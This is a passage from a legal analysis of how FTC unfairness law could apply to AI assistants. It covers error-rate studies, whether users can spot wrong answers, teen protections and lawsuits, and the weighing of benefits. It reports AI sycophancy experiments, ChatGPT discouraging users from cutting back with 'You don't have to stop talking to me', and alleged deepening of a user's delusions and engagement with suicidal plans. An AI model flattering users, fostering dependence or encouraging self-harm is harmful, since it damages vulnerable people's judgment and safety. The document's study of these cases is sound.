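Sayyed mainly objects that the Commission assumes what it has to prove. When an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement itself, the Commission normally needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement, such as a survey. He regards slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, exaggerated sales talk that nobody takes literally. The Commission also cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, users accept answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on assistants, but not what they believe about how companies train them.

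*International Harvester* strengthens his objection. There, the Commission refused to infer a promise about a particular hazard from the sale of a tractor, and held that it should judge silence under the unfairness test. A company's silence about its training goals looks much the same unless its advertising implied something about them. The Commission therefore needs the implied claim to bring these cases as deception, but that is the part of its theory with the least evidence.

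Critics also question what "accurate" means. A request for marriage advice has no single correct answer, though a question about the dose of a medicine may. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the Commission misunderstands both the word and how developers build AI systems. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer group NCLC, rejects the assumption that correcting a model's bias makes it less accurate. A model trained on biased records can be wrong about people, so correcting the bias may improve its answers.

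Other objections concern even-handedness. The Commission's examples of steering mostly involve left-wing goals, and it exempts some refusals that companies build in for safety or cybersecurity. Sayyed points out that refusing a request also steers the user away from what they wanted. He thinks the same rule should apply to every undisclosed goal, and that companies should be liable only where the Commission can prove what users expected and that the difference between that and what they got mattered to them.

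Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, compare AI companies with encyclopedia publishers, which long promised accuracy and impartiality without the Commission checking their articles for bias. They argue that the Commission cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective, which raises First Amendment problems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, likewise object to the government acting as the "arbiter of truth". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organizations signed, also asks the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

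These objections are much weaker against a warning about medicine doses. The correct dose is a matter of fact, and the company's test results would show how often the model gets it wrong. The Commission could require the company to disclose those results without judging anyone's politics.

The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would only state how the Commission reads Section 5, and a court could read that section differently.

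## Whether users can detect an assistant's errors

A general notice might still be enough if ordinary users could spot bad answers with modest effort. Researchers have tested the assistants many times but have run fewer experiments on their users.

### How often assistants are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study it conducted with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

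Fewer than half of those answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Such problems affected 20% of all answers, and the four assistants had similar rates. Sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim beside it, were the most common and affected 31% of all answers. When broadcasters asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot named him in the same reply that gave the date of his death.

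Several groups tested newer models in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers voting questions that researchers put to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June test of six assistants on voting rules in ten states. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study of more than 3,100 news questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a personal finance test of 17 current models by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers.

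| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| News, February (Stanford HAI) | Wrong multiple-choice answer | About 12% overall, 4–6% for the three best models |
| Voting, January–February (States United) | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Elections, May (Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government) | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Voting, June (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Wrong or outdated answer | 12%, or 29% with incomplete answers |
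| Personal finance, September (Saturn, in Randall) | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline wrong or missing | 57% |

The rates differ so much partly because the testers counted different things. An answer about pensions that gets every stated fact right but omits one deadline fails Saturn's test but could pass States United's. Invented rules made up only 6.1% of the failures Saturn found, or roughly 3.5% of all answers. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is 98% likely to be right, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong.

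The results also depend on which questions were asked. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with new or disputed election rules, where they expected assistants to do worst. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose assistants handle money questions badly. States United's zero comes from a set list of questions about three states, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor still left someone out 88.9% of the time.

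None of these tests used a random sample of what people ask. OpenAI came closer in 2025, when it measured errors in real ChatGPT traffic. It found at least one major false claim in 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, 11.6% from the standard version of GPT-5, and 4.8% from the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

Newer models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, offered to paying subscribers, cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with the previous default model. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well on medical, legal and financial prompts but improved by only about 30% on others. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for this test, so taking 60% off the 2025 figures would not give a reliable current error rate for ordinary use.

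Error rates also vary by language and between free and paid models, which an average does not show. In the Stanford audit, the chatbots answered 79.3% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with at least 88.9% for each of the other five regional services. De la Fuente and colleagues found 71% of answers accurate and complete in English but 55% in Spanish. According to Randall, free models failed Saturn's test 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so people who cannot afford a financial adviser may also get worse answers.

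The assistants did especially badly when the question contained a mistake. The Stanford researchers changed one detail in some questions, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. A person who has misremembered a detail is unlikely to notice when the answer repeats the mistake.

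### How well people recognize wrong answers

Surveys suggest that many users know in general that AI assistants make errors. According to Stanford HAI, about half of American adults who get news from chatbots say they have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can pick out a model's wrong answers. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, either trivia or multiple-choice questions from subjects such as science and law. Participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most had no expertise in the subjects, like a consumer who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar topic.

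The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often participants gave the right answer the higher estimate. Random guessing would do so in 50 of every 100 pairs. The 122 participants who saw the models' normal explanations did so in about 59 or 60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, ranked the right answer higher in 75 to 78. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally thought the models were more accurate than they actually were.

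Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This weakens the advice to read answers carefully, because a wrong answer can come with a long and plausible explanation. Randall reports that wrong answers in Saturn's test also had the same fluent and authoritative tone as correct ones. Users also cannot count on an assistant to decline questions it cannot answer correctly. In the EBU study, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

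Steyvers and colleagues also had the models express low, medium or high confidence in their answers. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers more accurately. This suggests a company can help users by passing on information it already has. The Commission could compare this information to the octane numbers that filling stations once withheld from drivers.

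But the participants did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording matched. They usually accepted the model's choice, and when they replaced it with their own, they were right only 33% of the time. They knew that an answer was doubtful but did not know the correct one. A user at home could look it up, so stated doubt may help users more there than it did in the experiment.

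The models in this study are several generations old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Newer models' errors may be easier or harder to recognize. If newer models make fewer errors, people get less practice at spotting them, and the obvious errors are probably the first to disappear.

In an Oxford trial of medical self-assessment with about 1,300 participants, the models did well when researchers tested them alone, but the people who used them did not. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the reply, and a test of the model alone leaves out both steps. A company that cites its model's score on medical questions has therefore not shown that patients who use the product will reach the right decision.

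### What the fact-checking figure measures

The FTC's July 2026 proposal claims that users accept answers unchecked more than 90% of the time, a figure that appears to come from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Anthropic analyzed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, looking for 11 behaviors that it considers signs of skilled use. One was checking facts and claims that matter, which Anthropic found in 8.7% of the conversations.

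This figure is a share of conversations, not of answers or errors, and many of those conversations may have contained nothing to check, such as a request for a birthday poem. Anthropic also counted only checks that were visible in the chat, so it missed users who opened another website, phoned a pharmacist or already knew the answer. The figure therefore probably understates how often people check the things that matter.

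Other features of the sample could push the figure the other way. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, and it thinks the users were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI. Newcomers who ask one question and leave may check less. People also checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often when Claude produced a document, an app or some code. Anthropic suggests that finished-looking work may discourage scrutiny, but it could not see whether users tested the code elsewhere.

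Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether the injuries were avoidable, because the legal standard depends on what consumers could reasonably have done, and the figure describes only what they did. A low rate may just mean that people are careless if a check is quick and the stakes are obvious, but not checking is sensible when it would take more time or money than it is likely to save.

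### When a check is worth its cost

A simple formula shows when a user gains by checking an answer. It has four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *L*, the loss if the user acts on a wrong answer
- *d*, the chance that a check finds the error in time
- *c*, the cost of the check, including the user's time

Checking is worthwhile when the loss the user can expect to prevent, *p* × *L* × *d*, is greater than *c*.

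Suppose a user asks an assistant when a tax form is due, and the penalty for filing late is $200. The user can check the answer against the official instructions in a few minutes, which they value at $5, and would catch four out of five errors this way.

- If 5% of such answers are wrong, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8. That is more than $5, so checking pays.
- If 0.5% are wrong, it prevents 0.005 × $200 × 0.8 = $0.80, so checking does not pay.

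The break-even point is $5 ÷ ($200 × 0.8), or an error rate of about 3.1%. Below that rate, checking takes more effort than it is worth, so a sensible user stops, and the remaining errors become harder to avoid.

The total injury may not fall steadily as the assistant improves. The table shows what happens if a million people ask the question and each checks the answer only when doing so is worthwhile.

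| Error rate | Do users check? | People who pay the penalty | Total penalties | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 10,000 | $2 million | $5 million |
| 3% | No | 30,000 | $6 million | None |
| 0.5% | No | 5,000 | $1 million | None |

When the error rate drops from 5% to 3%, the penalties triple because users no longer catch most of the errors. Users are still better off because they save $5 million worth of time. At a 0.5% error rate, both the penalties and the total cost are far lower than at 5%.

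As an assistant becomes more accurate, its maker's argument that users should have checked for errors gets weaker. The maker would then have to rely more on the other two parts of the test, by showing that the remaining injury is small or that the benefits outweigh it.

The formula also depends on users knowing the error rate, which they usually do not. Suppose an assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time overall but 5% of the time on tax deadlines. A user who judges by general experience will skip a worthwhile check of a tax deadline. A specific warning about tax questions would correct this.

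The company's argument is stronger when the possible loss is very large. With a loss of $20,000 and the other numbers unchanged, a $5 check is worth making if more than 1 answer in 3,200 is wrong. By the same reasoning, a parent should compare a medicine dose with the package even if the assistant is hardly ever wrong about doses.

### Errors that users can and cannot check

Some errors are easy to check. De la Fuente and colleagues report that Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November, a day late, in two answers. A voter who had reason to check could have found the right date on an official website in under a minute and easily avoided the injury.

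The company can make this kind of check easier by having the assistant direct users to the right source. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election website in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, but in only 33.6% of its other answers. States United attributes the difference to ChatGPT not having the voter's address, which means it has to refer them to the state's lookup tool. The company could presumably have it refer users to the state's website for registration deadlines too.

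Other errors are visible only to an expert. On Saturn's hardest questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, the models failed 88% of the time. A person who needs to ask such a question usually cannot judge the answer. In accounts Anthropic collected of how users check AI work, the obstacle users named most often was their own lack of expertise in the subject.

Whether it makes sense to have an expert check an assistant's work depends partly on the expert's fee. Suppose a translator charges $150 to check an assistant's translation of a lease and would find 95% of the errors, and that an error would cost the tenant $2,000. Hiring the translator is worth the fee only if the chance of an error is above about 8%. Below that, a sensible tenant relies on the assistant and bears the loss if the translation is wrong.

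When an assistant leaves something out, users often discover the error only after it has hurt them. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 16% of English answers incomplete or unclear, meaning that the main point was right but a voter who followed the answer could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. With no false statement to look up, the voter would have to read all the official rules to find the missing step.

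When an assistant acts without asking first, such as by buying a plane ticket, the user has no chance to catch an error beforehand. To argue that the user could reasonably have avoided the harm, the company would need to show that the user could have limited the assistant's permissions or undone the action afterward.

Some users can catch errors that others cannot. An accountant may immediately see that a tax answer is wrong, while a first-time filer never suspects it. If a company sells its assistant mainly to the public, showing that professionals catch the assistant's mistakes would not prove much.

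### The case that users can learn to protect themselves

An AI company could argue that people get better at using assistants with practice. Axios' *America's next class war* (2026) reports on an Anthropic analysis of more than a million conversations, which found that experienced users got better results. In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic found that people who built on earlier replies, instead of accepting the first one, were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context.

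Better results do not necessarily mean fewer undetected errors, though. Experienced users may write clearer questions or know which tasks to keep away from the assistant. Knowing which tasks to avoid would support the company's case, since it is one way to avoid harm. But people learn from an error only if they find out about it, and many never do. Anthropic also cautions that its findings are correlations, so they do not show that longer conversations make people more critical.

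Users can also ask a second assistant, which is often much quicker than looking up the answer. In the tax example with an error rate of 0.5%, a second opinion that takes 50 cents' worth of time is worthwhile if it exposes more than half of the errors. Assistants differ enough for this to be useful. In the June test of voting questions, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers in English 89% of the time and Muse Spark 61%, so the two must often have disagreed in substance or detail.

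Agreement between assistants doesn't establish that an answer is correct, because they can share the same error. In the EBU study, three of the four assistants named the wrong pope, and all four had difficulty with the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. Asking the same assistant again can expose some errors. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were mostly reliable, with a handful of clear inconsistencies. A user who sees an answer change has a reason to look further, but asking again won't expose a mistake that the model repeats every day.

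Built-in sources should be the most useful protection because the user can check the answer with one click, but they work only if the linked page supports the answer. The AI start-up Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches that produced Google's AI summaries for the New York Times. According to the Miami Herald, accuracy rose from 85% in the first round, in October, to 91% in the second, the following February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that users could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google says the study has "serious holes".

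A link can even make a wrong answer look right. In about a third of the errors in the Stanford audit, the chatbot had answered from a page that covered the same topic but gave different facts. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot used an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. A user who opened the site would have thought it confirmed the answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear connection between how an assistant cited sources and how accurate it was.

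A company that knew its links often failed to support the answers would have trouble arguing that users should have relied on them.

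## Children, people in crisis and users influenced by the assistant

The experiments on spotting errors used adults who could at least try to judge an answer. But a 13-year-old has little experience to judge advice by, and a person in a manic episode may be unable to judge it at all. Section 5(n) has no separate rule for these users. It applies only to injuries that "consumers themselves" could not reasonably have avoided, and it doesn't specify which consumers.

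### Susceptible consumers in the Unfairness Statement

In 1980 the FTC listed "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among the practices that keep people from choosing freely. It cited its 1975 case against Travel King, a travel agency that promoted trips to "psychic surgeons" for seriously ill people. The case was mostly about deception, but the Commission banned the advertisements instead of requiring fuller disclosure, and gave the patients' susceptibility as one reason. By the same reasoning, a better warning might protect most users of an AI assistant but not the most vulnerable.

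In the same footnote, the FTC conceded that undue influence is hard to define, so it limited itself to "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". An AI company would say that a friendly chatbot falls far short of that description.

When the vulnerable users are children, the Commission can also ask what their parents could have done, as it did in three cases about games.

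### The in-app purchase cases

In 2014 the Commission accused Apple, Google and Amazon of billing parents for purchases their children had made inside apps. A child playing a game might tap to get a "boatload of doughnuts" without realizing it cost real money. Apple agreed to refund $32.5 million and Google up to $19 million, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Amazon refused to settle, so only its case produced court rulings on what parents could have avoided.

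In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*, Judge Coughenour (2014) refused Amazon's request to dismiss the case. He wrote that consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they "could have made a free and informed choice to avoid it". He did not consider Amazon's parental controls then, because the complaint did not mention them. In April 2016 the court ruled for the Commission without a trial and rejected Amazon's argument about parental controls, as a summary on Mondaq reports. The table combines the two rulings, using the FTC's extracts from the second.

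| Amazon's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The app's page mentioned in-app purchases | Customers had to scroll down to see the notice, and it did not stand out from the text around it |
| Parents could have turned on parental controls | Most customers did not know that in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them |
| Parents could have asked for a refund | Many probably never noticed the charge, and seeking a refund took time, which was a further injury |
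| Children had authority to buy on their parents' behalf | The judge was not inclined to accept this without better legal support |

The court declined to issue an injunction because it saw no real danger that Amazon would repeat the violation, according to the law firm Hunton. Amazon later agreed to refund up to $70 million.

Under these rulings, a control helps a company's defense only if parents have reason to look for it. The court also judged parents by what an ordinary customer knew, not by what Amazon knew about its own billing system. An AI company would answer that parents in 2011 had never heard of in-app purchases, while parents in 2026 have read many news stories about teenagers and chatbots.

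The cases are also less helpful to the Commission because they involved unauthorized charges. Amazon's customers held the accounts and paid the bills, so they had at least some chance of noticing a problem. A teenager can open a free account with an AI assistant, and the parents will never receive a bill. This makes the injury harder to avoid, but without an unauthorized charge, the Commission must prove something more complicated.

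### Whose ability to avoid the injury counts

Suppose an assistant gives advice about fasting that most adults would recognize as dangerous, but that many 14-year-olds with eating disorders would follow. Those teenagers are the ones who would be hurt, but the company would want the court to ask what the average user could have done to avoid the harm, which is a simple test to apply. In *Neovi*, the court looked at the people whose bank accounts Qchex's users had drawn on, not at the public in general.

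The Commission could instead look at the group the company targeted. Under its 1983 deception standard, it already judges a sales practice aimed at a particular audience by its effect on a reasonable member of that audience. A companion app advertised to teenagers would have to be safe for reasonable teenagers. But makers of general-purpose assistants could say they target no particular group.

The third possibility is to count any vulnerable group that the company knows is present. The razor blade case against Philip Morris supports this approach, but it is weak precedent because it ended in a settlement. *Neovi* gives stronger support, since the court held Qchex responsible for predictable injuries to people it had never dealt with. OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it did not foresee users in crisis, since it has published estimates of how common they are.

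Every popular product reaches some people who cannot protect themselves. If their presence were enough to make a harm unavoidable, even the makers of kitchen knives and cough medicine could not argue that consumers can reasonably avoid being hurt. A sensible limit would be to count a vulnerable group only if the company can recognize its members, or the danger they are in, early enough to respond differently. Knife makers cannot tell who is using their knives, but AI assistants process what users write, and OpenAI already runs systems that look for signs of distress. No court has announced this limit, but it fits the cases better than a rule based on the average user.

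Adults in crisis need such a rule more than children do, because they usually have nobody with a duty to supervise them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that when he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If that is true, his illness had damaged the judgment he needed to protect himself. OpenAI could argue that he should have stopped using ChatGPT while he was well, but he would have needed to know then how it would respond when he was ill.

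### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they state an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations".

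In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, after running more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. The following findings from the group's *ChatGPT for Teens* bear most on avoidability.

| Protection | What the family has to do | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Teen version for minors | Give the teenager's true age, or rely on OpenAI's estimate | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched, even when testers said they were 13 |
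| Alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Link the accounts | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, in explicit conversations lasting up to an hour |
| Reminders to take a break | Nothing | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Referral to a crisis hotline | Nothing | Given in 23% of the cases that warranted a crisis resource, down from 33% before the launch |

OpenAI disputes the result on alerts. It told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying this made the findings "inaccurate". Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts it tested for weeks did produce four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after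 the first crisis-level message, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic.

Even OpenAI's explanation causes it some difficulty, because it mentioned the three-hour delay on a help page only after seeing the draft report. Parents who had linked their accounts before then could reasonably have thought the alerts were already on. A parent who relies on an alert that does not come may also supervise less closely than one who never had the feature.

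Common Sense Media's comparison of the product before and after the launch has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the new teen settings may not explain the differences. The results were also mixed. The share of responses that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the clinicians who reviewed the answers judged much of their content sound. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates.

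Nobody disputes that linking the accounts is optional and that the teenager can undo it at any time, and this may be the most important fact for avoidability. With Amazon's parental controls, the parent was at least the one in control. Before it tested the product, Common Sense Media had also warned that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

Low adoption limits how much injury even a good control can prevent. If 25% of families link their accounts, and alerts reach the parent in time in 60% of those families' crises, the alerts would help in 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% of all crises. The company could still argue that the other parents had a free and practicable means of protection and chose not to use it, like the credit card customer in *Davis* who did not scroll down. That argument would be good if the company had told parents plainly what could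 happen and how to link the accounts, but poor for a teenager who had registered as an adult, because the parents could not link an account they did not know about.

### How an assistant can weaken the user's judgment

The avoidability part of the test assumes that consumers can judge a product without being influenced by it. A farmer's tractor had no influence over whether the farmer believed it was safe, but an AI assistant may become the adviser that the user consults about everything, including whether to trust the assistant.

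The first two questions the cases ask are whether users had reason to expect the harm and whether they had the means to avoid it, and users need both at the same time. On the first day, users can easily stop, but they have no reason to. After three months of agreement and comfort from the assistant, they may have good reason to stop but be much less able to see it. The company would point to how easily users could have stopped on the first day, and the Commission would point to how much harder it was for them to see the need by the last.

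An assistant's reply may weaken advice from friends that would normally help. When Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT that friends thought they talked to it too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave the same answer before and after the teen launch. Younger teenagers may be especially open to such reassurance. KPUG reports that, in Common Sense Media's research, teenagers aged 13 or 14 were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

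#### Experiments on sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether flattery changes people's judgment. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models sided with the writer of an online forum post in 51% of cases where the forum's members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

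The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

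This last result is the most useful for the Commission because, under the Unfairness Statement, it relies on consumers to abandon bad products, and people here preferred the product that had made their judgment worse. Competition would reward the company that flattered most, at least until the flattery became obvious, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

The experiments do not show a substantial injury. The participants were adults, the effects followed brief conversations, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships afterward. A person who refuses to apologize to a roommate has also not suffered the kind of harm Section 5 usually covers. The experiments support the claim that users may fail to notice sycophancy better than the claim that it leads to psychosis or self-harm.

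#### The OpenAI and MIT study

A longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), examined loneliness and dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

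People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so the study cannot show that heavy use caused these problems. Lonely people may have talked to it more.

The comparisons between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause, but they give the Commission mixed results. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but were associated with less dependence than open-ended ones. An engaging voice did not clearly make lonely people worse off, even though it might look like an obvious way to hook them.

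The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not measure whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off overall. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, far less than the users in the cases that have reached the courts.

### Persuasion and comfort are not coercion

Companion app users can close the app at any moment, unlike the dance studio customers whom salesmen kept in the room. Companies have always tried to be persuasive and likable, and many people value an assistant because it is patient and kind. Beales and other defenders of consumer choice fear that if the Commission could treat warmth as undue influence, it would be deciding which relationships are good for people.

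This objection is convincing for most adults. A widower who talks to an assistant every evening because he enjoys it has made a choice, and the case would fail anyway under the rule on emotional harm unless he had also suffered a tangible injury.

The footnote about "coercive-like practices" limits cases that depend on undue influence, but it does not settle every case, because coercion is only one way to prevent people from protecting themselves. International Harvester, for example, coerced nobody. If a company hid test results showing that its assistant endorsed delusions, or ignored a user's repeated statements about suicide, the Commission would not need to call the assistant's manner coercive.

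The FTC would also do better to challenge particular features than warmth in general. In one test, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about worsening signs of psychosis to ask which of two responses the user preferred. In another, an hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an app store rating. OpenAI can remove such requests without making ChatGPT less warm, and an order to do so would be specific enough to satisfy the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *LabMD*.

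### Raine and the Character.AI cases

Families cannot sue under Section 5, so they have taken these questions to court under product liability and negligence law. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that it continued to engage with his suicidal plans. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

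OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms by using ChatGPT without parental consent and getting around its safeguards.

In an unfairness case, this would be an argument that Adam or his parents could have avoided the injury. OpenAI's best evidence is that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam where to find help. The terms are weaker evidence, since requiring parental consent protects nobody if the company does not check for it, and Common Sense Media reports that ChatGPT's signup process still does not check. Adam's parents could not have used ChatGPT's parental controls, because OpenAI did not introduce them until September 2025. If the complaint is right about the flagged messages, the company had more warning of the danger than his parents did.

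It remains unsettled whether OpenAI is legally responsible for such deaths. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes families who have gone to a San Francisco courtroom and are still waiting for an answer. They include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The father's suit is one of three that the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws that same month.

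The cases against Character.AI, whose app let users talk to fictional characters, began earlier. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the deaths. By October the company was bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

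Before it settled, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The Commission could cite that decision against other makers of companion apps as evidence that a company can treat minors differently. Those companies would reply that such a ban is only as reliable as its age check.

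## Benefits weighed against the injury

An AI company can still win after the Commission shows that the company's assistant caused substantial injury that users could not reasonably have avoided. Under Section 5(n), the practice is lawful if "countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition" outweigh the injury, and the Commission has the burden of showing that they do not.

In the Unfairness Statement, the FTC said that most business practices have both drawbacks and benefits, and that it would act only against a practice that is "injurious in its net effects". Its example was a seller who leaves out complex technical data about a product, which makes it harder for buyers to compare products but may also lower the price.

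The FTC also promised to count the burdens a remedy would place on society, including "reduced incentives to innovation and capital formation". If an order made a developer test every new version for six months, those burdens would include the delay in improvements for users as well as the developer's testing expenses. But a remedy can also improve incentives. The FTC's example was the Holder Rule, which lets a customer who bought defective goods on credit raise the defect as a claim or defense against the lender. The FTC expected lenders to start policing the sellers they financed. An order against a company that supplies models to dangerous companion apps might similarly lead it to check its customers.

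The statute does not list the company's own profit as a benefit. Yet in *International Harvester* the Commission counted avoiding the $2.8 million cost of a warning campaign as the main benefit of staying silent. Counting a company's savings makes sense if competition leads the company to pass them on to customers as lower prices. An AI company that skipped a safety test but charged subscribers the same as before would have a weaker claim that consumers gained.

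### How courts have weighed benefits

Courts have usually dealt with benefits briefly, because the companies had little to show. In *Neovi*, the case about unverified checks, McKeown covered them in three paragraphs. A law professor who studied payment systems explained in a declaration for the FTC that all large banks offered the same services more cheaply and securely, and that PayPal and others had similar products. Qchex's emailed checks were fairly unusual, but many businesses did not accept them, and recipients had to buy special ink and paper to print them. Qchex answered with a short declaration from one of its executives, which the trial judge dismissed as "the epitome of uncorroborated and self-serving testimony".

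The professor's evidence mattered because a product's benefit is what it offers beyond the alternatives. If a free public website answers a health question well, a user who asks an assistant instead gains only the time saved. The gain is larger for someone who cannot read the website's language or does not know which illness to look up.

In the Amazon case about children's purchases, the company argued that customers preferred a "seamless, efficient mobile experience". According to the FTC, the court took this as a claim that not asking for a password was itself a benefit, and rejected it because Amazon could have offered a streamlined experience and still obtained informed consent. An AI company that defends a lack of warnings by saying they annoy users should expect the same answer if it could have warned users without annoying them much.

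A numerical comparison of costs and benefits would often be unnecessary and sometimes impossible, according to the 1993 Senate report on Section 5(n), quoted in Ohlhausen's *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* (2016). But the Commission must still evaluate both carefully by "gathering and considering reasonably available evidence". AI companies hold a great deal of such evidence, so a case that ignored the company's own records would be hard to defend after *Rytr*, where the commissioners faulted the complaint for lacking even qualitative evidence on benefits.

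### The whole assistant or the missing safeguard

The largest dispute is over which benefits count. A company that left out a safeguard would like to count everything its assistant does for users, but the Commission would count only what users gained from the omission, such as faster answers and fewer refusals.

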